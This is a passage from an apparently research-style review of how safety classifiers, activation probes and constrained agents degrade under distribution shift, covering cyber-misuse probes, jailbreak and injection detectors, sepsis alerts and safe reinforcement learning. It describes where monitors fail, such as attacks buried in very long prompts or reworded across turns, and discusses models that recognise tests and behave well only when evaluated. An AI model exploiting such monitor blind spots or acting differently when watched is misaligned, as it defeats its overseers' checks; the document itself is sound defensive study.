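Besides the shift, the choice of seed creates a tuning problem. On Mistral, MTK caught every prompt in the family at the 5% false-alarm limit with its released seed, which had ranked first by AUROC. The median catch rate across all 50 seeds tested was 30.3%, and someone deploying MTK on Mistral with a new seed should expect a rate closer to that.

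### When the calibration data are harder than the traffic

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a better result with a false-alarm limit. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads the activations of Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI, and flags harmful requests or assistance with cyberattacks. They calibrated it on 3,846 harmless traces, which are records of an AI agent's work including requests, reasoning and tool use. They set one threshold so that at most 5% of these traces triggered an alert, and a stricter one with a limit of 1%. Both thresholds stayed fixed for every result in the table. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

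| Harmless data | Items | Flagged at 5% setting | Flagged at 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test traces | 3,454 | 5.44% | 0.98% |
| – Synthetic traces | 1,413 | 2.48% | 0.21% |
| – Deployment data | 1,818 | 6.93% | 1.32% |
| – Handshake, a data vendor | 166 | 9.64% | 3.61% |
| – Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 57 | 19.30% | 1.75% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 3,217 | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| Harmless security requests | 750 | 5.73% | 2.00% |

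The false-alarm rate on all test traces was 5.44%, with a standard error of 0.52 points, so it is consistent with a true rate of 5%. Any tuning gap is therefore small, even though the team had used the same validation set to compare 108 configurations of each type of probe.

But the overall false-alarm rate held partly because the test set had nearly the same mix of sources as the validation set. The rate was 2.48% on synthetic traces and 6.93% on deployment data, so an operator whose traffic resembled the deployment data would exceed the limit. The 19.30% rate for Gray Swan is based on only 11 flagged traces, some of them related, and has a standard error of 8.6 points.

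On ordinary coding sessions, the false-alarm rate fell to about a ninth of the limit. The validation traces were deliberately hard and included a lot of legitimate security work, whereas most programming looks nothing like a cyberattack. Users benefit from the low rate, but it also means the threshold is higher than necessary for this traffic. An operator whose actual limit is 5% could lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

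The harmless security requests came from a public test of false refusals. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.73% of them. That rate isn't directly comparable to the limit, which applies to whole traces where the probe has many chances to raise an alert, because each security request is a single message. Within entirely harmless test traces, the probe flagged only 0.80% of the individual requests and actions that Alfano and colleagues had labelled. By this comparison, a security request was about seven times as likely to cause a false alarm. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 2.00% of the security requests, which exceeds the limit even without this adjustment.

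The direction of the change also depends on the detector. Alfano and colleagues calibrated two other probes and three general-purpose language models on the same validation traces. At the 1% setting, all three probes flagged 2.0–2.4% of the security requests, while the language models flagged 0.1–0.3%. We therefore can't predict whether a detector will exceed its limit just from knowing that new traffic is "harder".

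Labelling errors may inflate some of the measured rates. In traces that contained real misuse, the probe flagged 21% of the parts labelled as harmless. When Alfano and colleagues read flagged parts, many appeared harmful after all.

### A lower false-positive rate with much worse detection

A guardrail can stay within its false-alarm limit and still fail. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm detector on 40,000 Reddit posts. The detector had to recognize posts from a suicide-support community and pass posts from a teenagers' community. They tested it on 20,000 prompts and responses from a company's internal language-model logs.

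| Measure | Reddit test set | Company logs |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |

The detector's false-positive rate on the logs was about a fifth of its rate on the Reddit data, yet Zhang and Ren say that false refusals made guardrails like this one almost unusable in deployment. Their percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log entries concerned self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of them but also flagged 74 harmless entries. Most flags were wrong because self-harm was rare. With the detector's Reddit error rates, precision on the logs would have been even lower, about 20%.

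The more serious loss was in recall, and an operator who tracked only false alarms would have missed it. The logs may have resembled neither kind of Reddit post, so nearly everything in them got a low score. In a separate experiment, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The false-positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%, but recall fell from 96% to 70%. Some of that drop may have come from content lost in paraphrasing, since one of their published examples omits several sentences of the original post.

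Zhang and Ren retrained the detector with harmless log entries that the first version had wrongly flagged. Recall on the logs rose to 93%, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.09%, or about 18 entries. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, and Zhang and Ren describe no step to keep the two separate.

### The sepsis alert in hospitals

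Hospitals ran into similar problems earlier. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic recommended an alert at a score of 6, and several studies have measured how that threshold performs in different places.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The alert went off in 18% of them and missed 67% of sepsis cases. The published counts imply a false-positive rate of 17%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two emergency departments in Houston, where the same threshold flagged only 4.9% of visits. Over the whole hospital stay, the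 false-positive rate was 3.5% and the alert missed 59% of cases.

The two studies used different definitions of sepsis as well as different patients, so the fivefold difference in false-positive rates isn't due only to the change of data. Definitions also complicate the comparison with Epic's own results. Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of at least 0.76, compared with 0.63 in Michigan, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the measured performance of a locally trained model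 varied substantially with the definition.

COVID-19 allowed a cleaner comparison because the patients changed while the model, threshold and hospitals stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a threshold score of 6. The alert flagged 9% of patients per day in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

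That study didn't measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but staff still had to deal with every alert. For an operator with a limited review team, a rise in justified alerts can be as disruptive as a rise in false ones.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model can be adjusted to each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the adjusted model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It ranked patients better than the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, and the false-positive rate at that score from 4% to 17%, so even after local tuning, one hospital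 could not rely on a threshold set at another.

The sites with the highest false-positive rates were large referral centres, where patients are sicker and often develop sepsis later in their stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes an earlier study of nine hospitals, which found that the first version of the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Harmless security work may be the counterpart for a cyber guardrail, since it looks most like what the guardrail is supposed to detect.

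### False-positive rates from AI laboratories

AI companies have the data to test whether a false-alarm limit holds in use. Anthropic has published several relevant figures, but none of them gives both a classifier's false-alarm rate on test data and its rate in use at the same threshold.

The most informative figures come from a classifier that checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. mbgsec (2026), a security blog, quotes results in which a fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from real traffic. A second stage reviewed the flagged actions and cleared about 95% of the false alarms, reducing the false-positive rate to 0.4%.

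The second stage also cleared some actions that the system should have stopped. This raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate was measured on real traffic, a measurement most studies lack, but without a corresponding rate on test data, we can't tell how far it moved.

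Anthropic uses a similar design for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its chatbots against jailbreaks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false positives are acceptable at the first stage because it sends flagged exchanges on for closer inspection instead of refusing them. A published false-positive rate for such a system is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it applies to.

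*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on the newer system, reports that the previous version refused 0.38% of production traffic and that the new one has far fewer false positives. The refusal rate includes justified refusals. If a share π of all requests is harmful, the share refused is πr + (1 − π)f, where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than 0.38%/(1 − π), which is barely above 0.38% when harmful requests are rare. That puts the ceiling at about 3,800 wrongly refused requests per million, but there is again no earlier test rate to compare it with.

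Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announces an update that reduced the number of biology questions sent to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. A relative reduction is harder to use because it doesn't give the false-positive rate before or after the update. Still, a reduction that large suggests the original setting was much stricter than Anthropic wanted for everyday questions about health and biology.

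Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports no false positives and 94.8% recall for a classifier of nuclear-weapons queries, measured on hundreds of synthetic prompts. Even 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1% on prompts of that kind. At a rate of 1% in use, the classifier would raise 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The rate in use could also differ from the test rate because real students' questions about nuclear engineering may differ from the synthetic ones.

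## Do guardrails recognise harm from sources they were not tuned on?

An operator can correct a misplaced threshold as long as the detector still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. This ranking often gets worse on prompts from new sources, because the detector has partly learned what its training datasets look like instead of what makes a prompt harmful. Among detectors that are almost perfect on familiar sources, those trained on varied data have done moderately worse on new sources, while those trained on a single source of harmful prompts have missed most attacks from new sources.

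### How a detector can score well without recognising harm

Shortcut learning means solving a task with a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Safety datasets make this easy, because developers often take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. If a collection of office emails is entirely harmless, a detector can label them all correctly by recognising what emails look like, without learning anything about harm.

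A detector could score well on Fomin's benchmark by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without recognising harm. The benchmark contains 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for testing, which left 17. Six of these contain only harmful prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six are mixed. If a detector could identify only a prompt's dataset, it could score each prompt by the share of harmful prompts in that dataset. Based on the published counts, this detector would have an AUROC of 0.97 on the benchmark, but it would do no better than chance on a dataset it had never seen.

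Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from a language model's activations. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation can't expose this problem, because each part of the data contains prompts from every dataset. Fomin instead used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
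3. Score every prompt in the missing dataset.
4. Put it back and repeat with the next dataset, until all 17 have scores.
5. Calculate accuracy for each dataset, and AUROC for all the scores together.

The probes were logistic regressions on activations from the end of the user's message. The table compares the two kinds of evaluation for the four main language models.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets | Loss in points |
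|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Nearly all of this is shift gap (see the first section).

Some of the loss may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. That can't explain all of it, because the ranking within a single unseen dataset was sometimes poor too. On the six mixed datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

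The size of the loss varied widely between datasets. Six had official test sets, so the probe's performance on new prompts from a dataset can be compared with and without that dataset in its training data. The figures are for Llama with a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when unseen | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and ordinary prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
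| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and ordinary prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (office emails, all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and ordinary prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and ordinary prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

For the Enron emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A developer could not have predicted these losses from the type of content. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content, but the Llama probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other when each was unseen. Detection also varied with the language model. The Llama probe caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

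Finished guardrails also caught some kinds of harm much better than others. With both at a 3% false-positive rate on harmless prompts, LlamaGuard caught 97% of direct harmful requests and the Llama probe caught 64%. LlamaGuard caught 27% of injections hidden in documents and emails, while the probe caught 60%. LlamaGuard's developers trained it to detect direct harmful requests but not injections.

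Datasets that contain only one class can't explain all of the loss, because mixed datasets had large losses too. Another possible cause is that datasets disagree about what counts as harmful, in which case no detector could do well on all of them. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that existing safety datasets each cover only some of the risks and classify them inconsistently. They built a benchmark of 32,460 samples, labelled by humans under one scheme of 15 categories. Re-labelling Fomin's datasets under a single scheme would show how much of the loss comes from disagreement.

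### Looking for the shortcuts inside a probe

To find out which parts of a probe depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and which ideally each correspond to one recognisable concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Write w for feature j's weight in the full probe and w with the superscript (−i) for its weight after retraining without dataset i. The feature's retention is

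$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3 after the developer removes datasets A, B and C in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so its retention is 0.15. Most of its apparent value depends on having dataset C in the training data.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

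A feature can have low retention and still detect real attacks. If only one dataset contains a certain type of attack, a feature that detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is left out. Mosscap contributed more shortcut features than any other dataset, but it also supplied nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so some of the features counted as shortcuts may be real signs of an attack.

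Removing the Llama shortcuts changed AUROC on unseen datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because the remaining features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either. Three changed how much each dataset or type of attack counted in training, and a fourth balanced harmful and harmless examples. A fifth trained the probe against a second classifier used to identify the dataset. Of the last two, one removed the shortcut features and the other removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The overall effect on unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

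Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets gave the worst result. Removing 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry information about harm. Removing them raised performance by 21 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, so a developer who tested this remedy on only one of those datasets would have reached the wrong conclusion about it.

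David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later got a larger improvement by appending a short instruction to each prompt, asking the language model to classify it, and reading the probe at the end of that instruction. They tested this on three language models, again leaving out one dataset at a time. On Llama, average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936. The instruction improved the ranking about as much when it asked for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as when it asked for "malicious" and "benign".

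At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the instruction's wording strongly affected recall. Llama's average recall was 31% without an instruction, 51% with the meaningful labels and only 22% with the meaningless ones, even though the meaningless labels had raised AUROC. With the meaningful labels, its recall on individual datasets ranged from 31% to 94%. On one dataset, the meaningful instruction reduced Qwen's recall from 15% to 0.5%. These figures are optimistic for a deployed system, because the threshold was set on the same harmless prompts used to measure the false-positive rate.

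### What a probe learns from a single harmful dataset

The losses are far larger when the training data are less varied. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and tested it on three datasets it hadn't seen. The table shows some results for two sizes of Llama.

| Model and harmful training data | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Dolly (harmless) passed | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
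|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| 70B, BeaverTails | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The 70B probe trained on BeaverTails flagged 14.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and 13.0% of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so its flags did not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones on these two datasets. None of the seven language models tested did well, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

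Varied training data seem to help, but having one similar dataset may matter more than having many different ones. Fomin's probe on the 8B Llama model caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench, but when Fomin tested on one of these datasets, the other remained in the training data, and the two produce similar activations. When Fomin left all direct harmful requests out of training, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, not far above the best probe in the table. The comparison with the table is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and samples.

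In the first of a series of controlled tests of what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases. These classifiers reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%, so high accuracy on such data is no evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than vocabulary.

Next, they had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. This produced harmless prompts in the style of the harmful dataset, such as a question about how to make bread. Probes trained on the originals wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When a language model then paraphrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets.

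The paraphrasing test didn't include paraphrases of the original harmful prompts, so it can't rule out that a probe might classify anything written in the paraphrasing model's style as harmless. Paraphrasing did lower the recall of the self-harm detector described in the previous section, from 96% to 70%, when Zhang and Ren applied it to the detector's test posts.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. So the probes were responding to particular words as well as to phrasing.

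Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96% of the time. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use this ability. However, they asked only about obviously harmful and ordinary harmless prompts, not the innocent rewrites that the probes had misclassified. The models might have flagged some of those as unsafe too.

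### Training data that remove the easy cues

These failures could come from the training data or from limits on what probes can learn. Results from training on harder data suggest that the data are a large part of the problem.

XSTest pairs its 250 innocent questions with 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words, so vocabulary alone is a poor guide to harm. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four language models. On types of question left out of training, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text, so the probes must have used something beyond the words.

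The advantage was less reliable on 2,474 prompts from other sources, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Changing the language model caused much less trouble in this experiment than changing the source of the prompts. Moving a probe unchanged from a model to one of its successors reduced AUROC by at most 0.015 on these prompts.

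In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used matched examples on a larger scale. They found that in many publicly available safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, and that probes can score almost perfectly after training on only 32 examples. They built six datasets, each with up to a million examples, in pairs that differ only in the part that decides the label. In a test of factual truth, for instance, the two statements in a pair name different branches of the US military.

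On these data, probes needed far more examples, and larger language models helped. With a million examples of true and false statements, probes ranked a pair wrongly 18% of the time on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 5.6% of the time on one with 72 billion. Wang and colleagues may have seen no benefit from size because their probes could reach almost perfect training scores without using any extra information in the larger models. But Wu and Wei produced their test and training examples with the same procedure, so their results don't show how well such probes would work on a new source.

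### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Inputs to production systems change in format as well as source. Kramár and colleagues designed Google DeepMind's study of cyberattack detection around such changes. The table shows which kinds of prompt they used at each stage.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security requests | yes | no | yes |
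| Harmless security conversations with several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Very long harmless prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | no | no | yes |

They deliberately set thresholds on data that differed from the test data (see the first section). An operator is in the same position, since nobody can calibrate on future traffic.

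The same difference made it harder to choose among random seeds. The seed with the best validation result often did much worse on the test data than the best of the 100 seeds. For one architecture, the chosen seed had a weighted test error of 0.045, and the best seed had 0.022. Part of that gap is selection noise, because the best seed on the test data was partly lucky. But Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led to better choices.

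Long prompts caused the most striking failures. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens (the word fragments a model reads) missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a prompt that long, so even a very high score for it hardly changes the average.

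An attention probe is supposed to avoid this by giving important tokens more weight. If one token's attention score exceeds the scores of n other tokens by s, its share of the total weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}.$$

The token needs a lead of ln n to receive half the weight. That lead is 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 13.7 among 900,000. Training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large lead, which probably explains the 88% miss rate on very long prompts mentioned in the first section.

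Taking the highest-scoring token instead of an average solves the dilution problem, but a long harmless prompt gives the probe more chances to produce a high score by accident. For independent normal scores, the earlier bound on the expected maximum, √(2 ln N) standard deviations, rises from 3.7 for 1,000 tokens to 5.2 for 900,000. A threshold set on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

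Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares its error rates with those of other probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompts.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
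|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, long prompts added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

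Using the new architecture worked almost as well on long prompts as training on them did, and it avoided making training 22 times as expensive. Several probes also caught nearly all the known jailbreaks without being trained on any, so unfamiliar kinds of prompts aren't always difficult for probes.

Neither approach solved the problem of multi-turn or reworded attacks. The probe with ten-token windows still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of the reworded ones. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data was associated with smaller improvements on both, although some of these differences could be due to the choice of seed. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the study hardly tests how much adding more would help. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks of both kinds, though still some of each, and cost much more to run.

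The automated search tried about 2,500 architectures and used some long prompts to score them. Of the other probes, only the attention probe trained on long prompts was exposed to such prompts before the final test. This could have favoured the search, but Kramár and colleagues think it gave no significant advantage, because the architecture it found also did well on a different model with different data. They also report that some of the search's early progress came from lucky seeds, and that its gains were smaller on the test data than on the validation data.

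### When the model can recognise a test

All these detectors look for harmful input. Developers also want monitors that detect harmful conduct by the model itself, and a detector that works on input may not work for this. If a model refuses nine out of ten harmful requests, then using a perfect detector of harmful requests to monitor its conduct produces nine false alarms for every harmful response.

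Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, argue that developers should validate safety probes against the model's responses. One of their probes, which read only the prompt, predicted whether Llama's response would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.983, using another language model's verdicts as the labels. Among harmful requests alone, it could also predict which would get unsafe responses.

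Monitors of a model's behaviour face a further difficulty, because the model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. Prompt filters mostly avoid this problem, since an attacker's prompt is the same text either way. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of certain situations in real use, but recognises 80% of staged versions as tests and always behaves well in those. The staged tests would show misbehaviour in only 0.4% of cases. More tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no closer to 2%.

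If a model can recognise tests, a probe trained on its activations could also learn a shortcut. Real misbehaviour is rare, so developers often have to stage it, but they can collect harmless examples from ordinary use. If the model's activations differ between staged and real situations, the probe can separate the two classes by detecting the staging. It would then score well on held-out examples from the same collection but could miss misbehaviour in deployment, where nothing is staged. Developers can reduce this risk by staging harmless examples in the same settings as the harmful ones, much as XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes.

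Even then, the misbehaviour in the tests may differ from misbehaviour in real use. Checking this requires confirmed cases from real use, which are scarce. Anthropic, for example, had only 52 for its coding agent.

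## Do safety limits learned in one environment hold in another?

A safety-constrained agent learns in an environment, usually a simulated one, and its safety limit applies to its behaviour there. The environment where it is later used is rarely the same, because machines wear out, traffic changes and patients differ. In most of the tests described here, agents that had met their safety requirements in training failed to meet them under new conditions. Most of the agents that stayed safe had trained with a margin for error or had their actions checked at run time.

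### Why training leaves the cost close to the limit

In the constrained Markov decision process from the first section, a policy's expected reward J_R and expected cost J_C also depend on the transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Training keeps J_C(π, P) within the limit d. If the agent later encounters different transition probabilities P′, its expected cost becomes J_C(π, P′), which may exceed d because training did not constrain it.

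Lagrangian methods enforce the limit with a multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi, P) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi, P) - d\big).$$

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) uses an objective of this kind and describes its limit as "a safety threshold that can be tuned". After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost Ĉ and updates the penalty with a step size η:

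$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big).$$

The penalty rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit, d, and falls while the cost is below it. As the penalty falls, the policy takes more risks for more reward, and the cost climbs again. The process can settle only when the cost equals d, or when the penalty has fallen to zero and the policy with the best reward stays within the limit anyway. If the limit is binding, meaning the best unconstrained policy would break it, the cost has to settle at d.

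Many experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI researchers released in 2019, or its successors. A robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur cost for entering hazards. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that earlier work on these tasks used a cost limit of 25, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still does. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a Lagrangian method finished training on four of the tasks with average costs between 22.7 and 25.6, as it should under a binding limit of 25.

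In practice, training doesn't always settle at the cost limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, tested eight constrained algorithms. On one button-pressing task, seven of the eight exceeded the limit by 13% to 119% without any change of environment. On a running task with a speed limit, seven of the eight finished below two-thirds of the permitted cost, so their costs could have risen by half without exceeding it.

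### How much margin a change of dynamics needs

Suppose training ends with a policy's expected cost exactly at its limit of 25. If new dynamics raise that cost by 10%, to 27.5, the agent breaks its limit. Its reward may barely change, so a developer who monitors only reward might not notice the violation.

To absorb a proportional rise ρ, the developer has to train against a stricter internal limit d′:

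$$(1+\rho)\,d' \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d' \le \frac{d}{1+\rho}.$$

Keeping cost within a limit of 25 requires an internal limit of 22.7 if cost rises by 10% in the new environment, 16.7 if it rises by 50%, and 12.5 if it doubles. This assumes that the more cautious policy's cost rises by the same proportion, which may not be true because a different policy visits different states.

A margin of 2.3 is also small compared with the variation between training runs. The four average costs above have reported spreads of ±3.6 to ±6.5, so an unlucky run could use up the margin even if the environment stays the same. If the developer trains several agents and keeps the one with the lowest measured cost, part of that agent's apparent margin will be luck, which adds a tuning gap to the shift gap.

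Much stricter limits can also cause problems. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* set the limit to zero, training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods never earned a reasonable reward. Even at a limit of 25, Lagrangian training can be sensitive to the learning rate. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* needed a rate of 0.000005 on navigation tasks. At 0.0003, which worked for its running tasks, the reward on one navigation task fell to about zero.

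### Eight algorithms tested on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues' diabetes testbed gives the most detailed evidence on transfer. Each virtual patient is a set of equations for how the body absorbs sugar and responds to insulin. Every five minutes, the agent recommends an insulin dose and a meal. It receives glucose readings, recent doses and upcoming meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or other physiological parameters.

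The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one. Each of these three groups has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, which makes nine cohorts of ten patients. In each cohort, Kwon and colleagues trained the eight algorithms on patient 1 in one-day episodes with a cost limit of 100, then tested the policies on patients 2 to 10 for seven days at a time.

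They judged safety by two clinical measures instead of the cost used in training. Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and should exceed 80%. The risk index penalises both low and high glucose, and should be below 5. The table gives averages over all cohorts and three random seeds.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
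|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The seven algorithms that met both criteria on the training patient all missed both on unseen patients. Their time in the safe range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. PCPO had already failed in training, so its result is no evidence about transfer. The longer test episodes don't explain the losses, because the figures for the training patient also come from seven-day episodes.

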